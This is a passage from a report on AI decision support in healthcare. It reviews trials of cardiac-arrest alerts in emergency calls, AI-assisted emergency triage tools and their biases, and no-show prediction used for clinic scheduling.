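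Some researchers have begun to use more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. It also found signs of over-reliance. In a live consultation, a wrong suggestion can change which questions the doctor asks next, and therefore which facts the doctor has when making the diagnosis. Studies that use written cases can't detect this effect because they give doctors the facts at the start.

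## Emergency calls: the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

Some decision-support software analyses emergency calls as they happen. The best-studied example, a tool in Copenhagen, processes the audio of each call and warns the call handler of a possible cardiac arrest. In a test on recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the handlers had, but in a later randomised trial it made no clear difference.

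### Recognising an arrest by telephone

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness within seconds, so someone else has to call. A handler who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Every minute without compressions makes death or brain damage more likely, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022).

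Handlers mainly ask whether the patient is conscious and whether the patient is breathing normally. If the answer to both questions is no, the caller should start compressions. The second question causes most of the difficulty. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from the international committee on resuscitation, reports that 30–60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp or snore for a while. Callers and handlers often mistake this for normal breathing. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of calls in England, gives examples of what callers say, such as "taking the odd breath".

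One analysis in ILCOR's summary estimated that dropping the breathing question would let handlers catch every arrest instead of 90%, but would also triple the number of unconscious patients they wrongly treat as being in cardiac arrest.

Copenhagen's emergency call handlers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, and handlers have typically missed about a quarter of these arrests.

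### The software and the recorded calls

The Danish company Corti built the software. It converts speech to text and estimates, every second, the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the handler's main screen. The alert doesn't show which words triggered it or how confident the model is. The handler is supposed to ask again about consciousness and breathing, and then decides what to do.

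Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest:

| | Software | Handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| PPV | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The software recognised 117 arrests that the handlers missed, while the handlers recognised ten that the software missed. However, the sensitivity figures use the software's classification at the end of the call, when it is too late to help the handler.

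### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the alert in live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The emergency service received 226,130 calls in that period, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls, and 5,242 of these entered the trial. The trial randomly assigned 2,581 calls to have the alert shown to the handler and 2,661 to have it withheld.

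Most of these calls turned out not to involve a cardiac arrest. The researchers excluded them, along with calls in which someone had already started compressions and a few other kinds, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Handler recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
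| Handler started compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet across all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, the software again had higher sensitivity than the handlers (85.0% against 77.5%).

### How a better model can add so little

The software and the handlers mostly recognised the same arrests. An alert can improve recognition only when the software is right and the handler would otherwise have missed the arrest. Let r be the share of flagged arrests that handlers recognise unaided, and c the share of the remaining ones in which the alert changes the handler's mind:

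Recognition with alerts = r + (1 − r) × c

In the trial r was 90.5%, so recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if handlers had acted on every correct alert. The observed rise of 2.6 points corresponds to a c of about 27%, so the best estimate is that the alert helped handlers catch about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. This estimate is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alert may have helped them catch none of these arrests or as many as 70%.

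The trial was too small to settle this. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between the software and the handlers in the 2014 recordings, but the handlers were already at 90.5%, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. A trial with a good chance of detecting a rise of 2.6 points would need roughly 1,700 arrests in each group, which would take about seven years at Copenhagen's rate.

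Alerts are hardest to act on in the arrests that handlers miss. The caller was at the patient's side in 67% of the 117 arrests that only the software recognised in 2014, compared with 83% of the arrests that handlers recognised. Suppose a woman calls from the hall about her husband, who has collapsed upstairs. An alert prompts the handler to ask again whether he is breathing normally, but she still can't see him. The handler has to send her upstairs or trust the software over her uncertain answer.

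### Late alerts, distrust, training and false alarms

The results for time are less favourable to the alert, because there was more room for improvement. The alert appeared after an average of 83 seconds, about 20 seconds before handlers recognised the arrest. When the alert was hidden, handlers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared, almost the same interval. Given the size of the trial, the alert is unlikely to have saved the full 20 seconds.

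Late alerts may explain part of this. Asking two questions and waiting for a frightened caller to check the patient could easily take 20 seconds. But late alerts can't explain many of the arrests that handlers never recognised, since the calls lasted nearly seven minutes on average.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that handlers did not comply with the alerts and should have received more training. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, suggest that handlers distrusted the software because it was often wrong and gave no reasons. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not measure trust or compare handlers with different amounts of training. The evidence of non-compliance is also weaker than it appears, because handlers recognised the arrest in all but 22 of the 318 calls.

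False alarms probably mattered more for what handlers learned about the software than for their workload. The whole call centre saw only about five alerts a day, of which about 82% were false. Many of the correct alerts were for arrests the handler had already recognised. Handlers saw roughly 85 alerts for each arrest they would otherwise have missed, so a single handler might work for months without seeing the software catch one. Sepsis Watch had the same problem at Duke, where physicians wanted to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught.

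The false alarms were less wasteful than the percentage makes them look, because in about two-thirds of them the patient was ill enough to get the full cardiac arrest response anyway. If handlers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free.

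Handlers' experience with the alerts may also have improved the control group's results, because the same people handled calls in both groups. In 2014, handlers recognised 85% of the arrests the software flagged, compared with 90.5% in the trial's control group, though recognition may have improved for other reasons in the intervening years.

Even if handlers had recognised every arrest, many callers would still have received no instructions for chest compressions. With the alert, handlers missed 22 arrests but gave no compression instructions in another 90 that they had recognised. Some of these callers could not reach the patient. Others were health professionals, whom handlers instruct less often. In a Finnish study cited by ILCOR, handlers gave instructions to 2% of professionals and 40% of relatives.

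### When the software stays silent

The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, so it could not show whether handlers become less careful when no alert appears. Handlers could infer little from the absence of an alert during the trial, because the system hid half of the alerts. In routine use, they might take it as a sign that the patient is not in cardiac arrest.

The software misses about 15% of arrests, often for reasons that would mislead a person too. In a later analysis of these errors, summarised by ILCOR, the caller had described a different condition in 31% of the missed arrests and said the patient was breathing normally in 28%. There was a language barrier in 23%. The software would therefore do little to stop a handler who relied on it from missing these arrests.

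### Design options for a call centre

The Copenhagen software only adds a warning to a call that a person runs. The designs in CIEHF's emergency-call example, described earlier, automate more of the work. In the assistive design, software also suggests a priority for the handler to approve. In the fully autonomous design, a chatbot questions the caller and software dispatches the ambulance.

Without AI, the handler has to know which questions to ask and what the answers and breathing sounds mean. This takes skill, but the handler practises it in every call.

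In the assistive design, the handler still questions the caller and so stays aware of what is happening. The handler must now also judge the software's flags and suggestions, which requires knowing how often they are wrong and in what kinds of call. CIEHF also describes a more automated version in which the software assesses the symptoms and dispatches the ambulance, and the handler only accepts or rejects the suggested priority. To reject it with good reason, the handler would have to assess the symptoms too, so the design either saves little work or weakens the handler's check on the software. CIEHF asks whether handlers would lose the ability to recognise ineffective breathing by ear if software routinely did it for them.

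Under full autonomy, the handler has no regular part in the call. Someone would presumably still have to take over when the chatbot fails, with little recent practice and without having heard the conversation. The design also ends when the ambulance is dispatched, which leaves open who would guide the caller through chest compressions.

A language model might do that. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR. Researchers compared its instructions with those that handlers gave in 12 recorded US emergency calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and the handlers covered 85%. For more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, ChatCPR covered 99% and the handlers 63%. The researchers scored the instructions against a checklist and did not test whether a panicking caller could follow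 them. ChatCPR has not yet guided anyone in a live emergency.

### Use and testing since the trial

Corti planned trials in four more European cities, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018). Amann and colleagues (2022) reported that Copenhagen was still using the software. But Lee, Kim and Chang, in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), consider AI far from routine use in ambulance services. Their search up to August 2026 found 18 studies, only two of them randomised trials. Eleven of the studies developed new models, but none tested them on independent data from elsewhere. The review covers only journal articles, so it may have missed services that use commercial software without publishing results.

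A Swedish study of recorded calls suggests that the main benefit of such software could be speed. ILCOR reports that the model recognised 86% of 851 arrests and the handlers 84%, but the model recognised 36% within a minute and the handlers 25%. This study also compared software with people, so it does not show whether handlers would act sooner on an alert.

### A Swedish trial of choosing between patients

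*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second randomised trial, on which low-priority patient should get an ambulance first. It took place in two Swedish call centres, when an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of the comparisons, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and could overrule the software.

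Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Sickness was judged by the NEWS2 score, using vital signs taken later. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's first choice 80.9% of the time when they could see it and 54.0% when they could not, so the advice changed their decisions. If they had always followed it, they would have chosen the sickest patient 72.2% of the time.

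The Swedish advice may have had more influence than the Copenhagen alert because of how the task was designed. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice and had to choose someone anyway, so following it took no extra work. The Copenhagen alert appeared unrequested during a conversation and called for more questions or a larger response. Some Swedish dispatchers may also have repeated comparisons when the software showed no advice, which suggests they wanted it.

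Those repeats are one reason to be cautious about the result. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The researchers also stopped it before reaching their target of 1,500 situations. The main result was only just statistically significant, and could lose significance if missing vital signs were filled in using a different set of random numbers. The trial did not measure whether patients did better, and it provides little evidence about cardiac arrests, which get an immediate response. No published trial has yet shown that an alert helps handlers recognise more cardiac arrests.

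The Swedish software also showed whether its confidence was high or low. The patient it marked was the sickest in 78.5% of cases when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Dispatchers followed the advice almost equally often at both levels (81.7% and 80.3%), so the display did not calibrate their trust to the software's accuracy.

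## Triage at the emergency department door

Triage nurses in more than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. Some hospitals now have software that suggests the level, and the nurse must decide within a few minutes whether to accept it.

### How a nurse arrives at a level

The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the patient gets level 1.
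2. Is the patient at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient gets level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs worrying enough for level 2 instead?

Five blood tests count as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids count, while tablets, crutches and simple wound care do not.

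Many patients who are not in obvious danger need at least a blood test and a scan, so a patient with a stomach upset and one with early appendicitis can both end up in level 3. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. Nurses had put 61.4% of the patients in level 3, and only 1.4% in levels 1 and 5 combined. For most patients, the level gives staff little help in deciding who should go first.

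The index also leaves a lot to judgement. Nurses in Taiwan, Brazil and Switzerland chose the right triage level for written cases only 56–60% of the time, according to *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients*.

### What a wrong level costs

Sax and colleagues compared each patient's triage level with the care they later received. For example, they counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient later needed a machine to help with breathing, and as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two resources. By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

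The over-triage figure overstates the nurses' errors, because a doctor may decide after an examination that a test the nurse expected is unnecessary. Patients in levels 2 and 3 who needed no resources made up only 7% of visits. The missed cases are more worrying, since nurses recognised just 66% of critically ill patients. Some of these misses look avoidable. Half of the level 3 patients who turned out to need an urgent drug received concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, and many of those given glucose were taking diabetes drugs that can cause it.

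Under-triage can delay treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, compared under-triaged patients with correctly triaged ones who had the same diagnosis. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered scans 2.4 minutes later and blood pressure drugs 33 minutes later for those who were under-triaged. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, these delays were 9 and 18 minutes respectively, and under-triaged patients spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on for further treatment.

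Under-triaged patients with a major heart attack had no meaningful delay, probably because triage nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for getting a heart tracing (ECG) quickly, whatever the patient's triage level. A hospital can therefore protect some patients from the effects of a wrong triage level without making triage more accurate.

The harm over-triage does to patients further back in the queue is harder to measure, because the records don't link one patient's early bed to another's long wait.

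### How TriageGO suggests a level

TriageGO is a triage tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and the medical technology company Radiometer sells. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. It uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three risks:

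- death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery
- admission to hospital

If the risk of death, intensive care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it suggests level 3, 4 or 5. Each hospital has its own version of the model.

TriageGO sorts less urgent patients by a different rule from the ESI. Under the ESI, a healthy 25-year-old with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan belongs in level 3. TriageGO might suggest level 4 because the patient will probably go home the same day. A nurse who disagrees with that suggestion may be applying the ESI correctly.

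The suggestion appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, along with reasons in plain language, for example that a fast pulse and the patient's age raised the risk. The software derives these reasons from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the measurements that produced it. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the nurse then has to agree or disagree and assign a level, which can differ from the suggested one.

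### Before and after TriageGO

Andrew Taylor and colleagues published the main study of the tool in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It covers three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system, which introduced TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues give these figures:

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
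| Patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients in levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers credited the tool with 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved. This is plausible, because patients in levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast track, where staff treat them without using a bed.

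*What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that nurses also became better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. Patients in the urgent levels went to critical care more than two hours sooner. Better triage is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since the wait for intensive care depends largely on whether a bed is free.

The study had no comparison group of departments without the tool. At the department that started first, the six months before the launch included the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many people with minor complaints probably stayed away. Their return could explain part of both the rise in visits and the shift to levels 4 and 5. It could also have shortened the median stay, because minor complaints take less time to treat. The researchers' adjustments may not have fully removed this effect.

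The researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so they could not tell whether anyone in the larger low-urgency group came to harm. This matters especially for chest pain, which became more common in levels 4 and 5.

The departments handled almost 10% more visits without adding staff. A rough calculation from the median stays suggests that about 3% more patients were in the departments at any moment, so the time saved does not seem to have reduced the staff's workload. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Levin and one of these colleagues receive royalties from the tool and work for a company in the same group as Radiometer.

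### When nurses disagreed with the software

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses who often agreed with it were generally better than the software alone at identifying high-risk patients, while nurses who rarely agreed with it were worse than the software alone.

A nurse who accepted every suggestion would do as well as the software, so if the researchers scored the nurses and the software on the same patients, any difference must come from the overrides. On balance, overrides by high-agreement nurses improved triage, and those by low-agreement nurses made it worse.

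The low-agreement nurses would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation. But the researchers point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been better clinicians, who could tell when the software was right. Pressing nurses to agree more would not teach them that skill, and it could prevent some helpful overrides.

### KATE and Infermedica

KATE is a machine-learning tool that also suggests an ESI level. The evidence from UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, isn't independent. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, a senior director at the group, says the accuracy of the nurses' levels rose from about 55% to 65–70%. Other improvement projects were running at the same time, and Shanahan doesn't explain how the hospital judged accuracy. If it counted KATE's own level as correct, the rise would show only that nurses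 agreed with KATE more often.

Shanahan also recalls a nurse who disagreed with KATE's assessment of how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse regretted not following the tool. A case like this can lead nurses to trust the tool too much, because a nurse who is right to override it rarely gets such clear confirmation.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compares three triage methods at one Istanbul hospital. A computer divided 18,000 adults equally among the methods, and nurses used the AI tool Infermedica, the ESI or the Manchester Triage System, a scale common in Europe. The average wait for a doctor was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with Manchester. Complications occurred in 4.4%, 7.2% and 10.3% of patients, respectively.

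These results are hard to trust. Judged by vital signs and symptoms, 20% of the Manchester group were in poor condition, compared with 10% of the Infermedica group, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study left out the most urgent patients. The paper reports an error rate of 0.93% for Infermedica, based on a review of 300 patients, but no whole number of errors out of 300 gives that percentage. Boğa warns against concluding that Infermedica caused the differences.

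### Language models tested without nurses

Language models can read a nurse's free-text notes, which older triage software mostly can't use. In most studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave a model the records of past patients and compared the triage levels it assigned with the clinicians'.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The two best models assigned the same triage level as the emergency physicians in 61.7% of cases.

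In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models' triage ratings with those of nurses, using the records of 16,107 walk-in patients at a German hospital. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step came close to the agreement usually found between two people. The models tended to be overconfident, and in 23% of cases their output varied substantially when the researchers repeated the test. Nurses would find it hard to learn what to expect from a tool that may rate the same patient differently on a second try.

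In a study of children, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o chose the same triage level as the physicians 76.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. A language model also outperformed nurses in Lille, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, but the test could use only the 657 of 73,236 visits with complete recordings and data, and these are unlikely to be typical. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used real triage conversations but excluded the two most urgent levels, so it can't show whether the models recognise the sickest patients.

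Agreement with clinicians is also an imperfect standard. If a nurse under-triaged a patient and the model chose the right level, the model's choice counts as an error. Comparing triage levels with patients' later outcomes, as the TriageGO researchers did, avoids this problem.

In real triage, information arrives gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that language models rely too heavily on the patient's main complaint and do not properly account for later findings. Nurses can make the same mistake, and the model would then confirm it instead of catching it.

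None of these studies showed the model's triage level to a nurse triaging the patient, so we can't tell from them whether nurses would catch the model's mistakes or adopt them. The evidence on nurses working with AI comes from other kinds of triage software.

### Differences between patient groups

In the Californian counts, nurses made both kinds of error more often with Black patients than with non-Hispanic White patients. They under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients, and over-triaged 34.6% of Black patients and 26.0% of White patients. These figures are not adjusted for differences in illness or between hospitals.

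Nurses over-triaged 41% of patients under 30 but only 17% of those aged 80 or over. After TriageGO was introduced, more young patients were in the low-urgency levels and more older patients were in the urgent ones. For young patients at least, the shift may have corrected a real tendency to over-triage.

Findings on which sex is under-triaged more often depend on the study method. In California, nurses under-triaged men slightly more often than women (3.7% versus 3.0%). But a Bordeaux study cited in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that identical cases received a less urgent triage level about 2.1% more often when the record described a woman.

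In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), the Bordeaux researchers measured sex disparities by training a language model to imitate past triage decisions, changing the patient's sex in each record and comparing the triage levels the model assigned to the two versions. Unlike the Californian comparison, this method keeps the illness the same, but it works only if the model imitates the nurses faithfully.

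The Californian method could also miss bias, because it uses the treatment that followed to check the triage level. If doctors failed to treat a seriously ill woman urgently, her low triage level would look correct. TriageGO could have a similar problem, because admission to hospital or intensive care is a doctor's decision. If doctors in the past admitted one group less readily than another with the same illness, the model may learn to rate that group as less urgent.

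Language models used for triage can themselves be biased. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* examines differences by race and sex and calls the bias pervasive. A hospital would need to check both the tool's suggestions and the nurses' final triage levels by patient group, since nurses may accept suggestions more readily for some patients than for others.

### Seeing the suggestion first

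TriageGO shows its triage level before the nurse has assigned one. This may anchor the nurse, who might start from level 4, for example, and look for reasons to change it instead of forming an independent view. A nurse who has already accepted level 4 may then give too little weight to signs that only the nurse can see, such as sweating.

The most direct evidence on the timing of AI advice comes from members of the public, not nurses. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, timing made no clear difference to physicians' overall scores, perhaps because most of the advice was good.

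The shift between levels at Yale New Haven suggests that TriageGO influenced nurses, but it doesn't establish anchoring, since nurses may have changed their minds for good reasons. To measure anchoring, researchers would need to know which level each nurse would have chosen without TriageGO's suggestion.

A nurse's independent judgement is also worth protecting only if it adds something to the model's prediction. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which nurses predicted at triage whether patients would be admitted. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. But predicting admission is only part of judging urgency, and nurses may add more in judging who can safely wait.

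Wong and Wong, in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, suggest running a language model alongside the nurse and flagging cases where their triage levels differ. The nurse could then decide first, but the software might flag many patients. If it agreed with nurses as often as the best models in Thessaloniki agreed with physicians, it would flag almost two patients in five. A hospital could limit the flags to patients the software rates as more urgent than the nurse does, but the software would then no longer help move patients from level 3 to a fast track.

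### Recording overrides

When nurses have to click "agree" or "disagree", the hospital gets a record of every override. If TriageGO suggests level 2, the nurse chooses level 3 and the patient collapses in the waiting room, the record shows that the nurse rejected a correct warning. If the software wrongly suggested level 3 and the nurse accepted it, the nurse could cite the suggestion in their defence. Nurses who fear blame therefore have a reason to accept suggestions, or to override them only towards a more urgent level. Overriding only in that direction would increase over-triage.

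At UMass Memorial, experienced nurses worried about their liability if the AI triage tool KATE was wrong. TechTarget reports that managers worked with the nurses' union to assure them that they had the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. In China, nurses who use AI triage can change the triage level it assigns, but *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* found no clear rules on the limits of this right or on who is legally responsible. Most of the emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* said that they check AI results themselves. This suggests that they are cautious, but interviews can't show how often they check on a busy shift.

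Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had all used an AI triage tool for at least three months. Nurses who felt able to question or override the tool without blame had a more favourable attitude to it. Worries about errors and liability seemed to make nurses with a favourable attitude slightly less inclined to use the tool, though this effect was uncertain. The survey measured attitudes only once and did not count overrides, so it can't show whether fear of blame stops nurses from disagreeing with the tool.

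Hospitals still need records of overrides to find where a tool goes wrong, and Taylor and colleagues needed data on agreement to compare nurses. But a manager could also use such data to rank nurses by how often they agree with the software, and nurses could rise in the ranking by accepting more suggestions without assessing patients any better. To test whether named records deter nurses from overriding the tool, a hospital group could store overrides under the nurse's name in some departments and anonymously in others, then compare how often nurses correct wrong suggestions.

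## Scheduling: predicted missed appointments and operating times

Unlike triage nurses, scheduling staff make decisions about patients who are not in the room, often weeks before the visit. Hospitals give them two main kinds of prediction. One is the chance that a patient will miss an appointment without warning, which a clinic can use to remind the patient or to double-book the slot. The other is how long an operation will take, which determines how many operations fit into a day.

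### Predicting who will miss an appointment

Patients miss about 23% of outpatient appointments worldwide, according to *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues. Models that predict these absences mostly use booking records, demographics and medical history. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) lists earlier missed appointments and a long gap between booking and visit as recurring predictors.

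The models vary greatly in quality. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a model that a rural Wisconsin health system built from its own records. More than 142 healthcare organisations use a ready-made model from Epic. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients at community clinics in Texas. Their paper, *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, reports an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than chance.

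Staff also need the prediction in a form they can use. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (Peng, 2023) describes a New Orleans health centre that at first planned to email doctors a spreadsheet of each patient's past no-show rate. The company that built the centre's software instead added up the predicted risks in each hour and displayed the total in colour. If four patients each have a 25% chance of staying away, the expected number of missed appointments is one, and the doctor might book one extra patient.

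That is easier to act on than four percentages, but it leaves out the uncertainty. There is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that all four patients will come, leaving no gap for the fifth.

### Two patients in one slot

Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot, and each has a 40% chance of missing it. If one patient's absence has no bearing on the other's:

- both come: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- one comes: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%
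- neither comes: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

With a single booking, the doctor would have nobody to see 40% of the time. Double-booking cuts this to 16%, and over 100 such slots the clinic sees 120 patients instead of 60. But in 36 of those slots both patients arrive, and one waits an extra 20 minutes. The delay then carries over to later patients until someone else misses an appointment, or the staff finish late.

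When two patients are booked into the same slot, the clinic gets most of the benefit, while the patients who turn up do most of the waiting. A patient who comes to a shared slot has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there too.

These figures assume that the prediction is right. If the software says 40% but the real risk is different, the results change as follows:

| Real chance of missing | Both come | One comes | Neither comes |
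|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 40% (as predicted) | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 29% | 50% | 41% | 8% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

When the software underestimates the risk, the clinic loses time. When it overestimates the risk, patients wait, and this seems to be the more likely error in a double-booked slot. Agovi and colleagues found that Epic's model was right on average but too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. They measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. It was 0.41. A rough correction uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of missing divided by the chance of coming:

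Real log-odds ≈ average log-odds + 0.41 × (predicted log-odds − average log-odds)

Patients in the Texas study missed 23% of appointments. With that average, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to a real risk of about 29%. If two patients each had a 40% prediction, the clinic would expect both to come about a third of the time, but both would actually come about half the time.

Absences can also have a common cause. If a storm stops the buses, both patients may stay at home, so an empty slot is more likely than calculated above. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Mount Sinai, a New York health system, checked its no-show model during severe weather. According to Flagel, the model's AUROC was 0.646 on normal days, and it performed worse in bad weather.

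### Longer waits for Black patients

Scheduling software usually looks for the timetable that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, showed that this puts the patients with the highest predicted risk of not turning up into overbooked slots or the slots right after them. Double-booking two high-risk patients causes less waiting overall because they are less likely to both turn up. Two patients with a 40% risk will both come 36% of the time, compared with 81% for two patients with a 10% risk.

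If one racial group has a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, its members get more of the bad slots. Samorani and colleagues used data on about 40,000 appointments (Healthcare IT News, *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*) from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. State-of-the-art scheduling made the Black patients wait about 30% longer. Removing socioeconomic factors did not eliminate the gap, probably because other information, such as past attendance, still differed between the groups.

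The researchers' remedy is to change what the software minimises:

- Usual cost = waiting time of all patients + idle time + overtime
- Race-aware cost = waiting time of the racial group that waits longest + idle time + overtime

Under the second rule, the software can't offset long waits for Black patients with short waits for everyone else. In tests on simulated and real data, the rule removed the disparity at a similar total cost. Methods that did not use race failed to achieve both fairness and efficiency. A clinic using the rule would have to give the software each patient's race, and some patients and managers might object. The rule addresses only differences between groups, so patients with high scores could still wait longer than others in their group.

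A US endoscopy trial in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review dealt with the waiting differently. When the model predicted an absence, the researchers offered other patients a "fast track" place in that half-day, without a fixed time. These patients agreed to risk a long wait or a postponement, and they got an appointment within two weeks instead of after more than 30 days. Clinics ran about half an hour longer on those days.

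### Using the prediction to help patients attend

A clinic can also use the same score to decide whom to call. A patient with a high score then gets help instead of a worse slot, and an overestimated risk costs one unnecessary phone call. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* recommends using predicted risk to allocate support, such as transport or flexible scheduling, and warns against using it to restrict access. Oikonomidi and colleagues found eight controlled studies of interventions that relied on a prediction:

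| What the clinic did for high-risk appointments | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an extra text message | 1 trial, 158,669 appointments | About 9% fewer missed |
| Telephoned the patient | 3 trials, 4,959 appointments | About 39% fewer missed (median) |
| Had a patient navigator call | 1 trial, 4,425 appointments | 7% missed, against 13% |
| Overbooked | 3 studies, 31,766 appointments | Effect on attendance uncertain |

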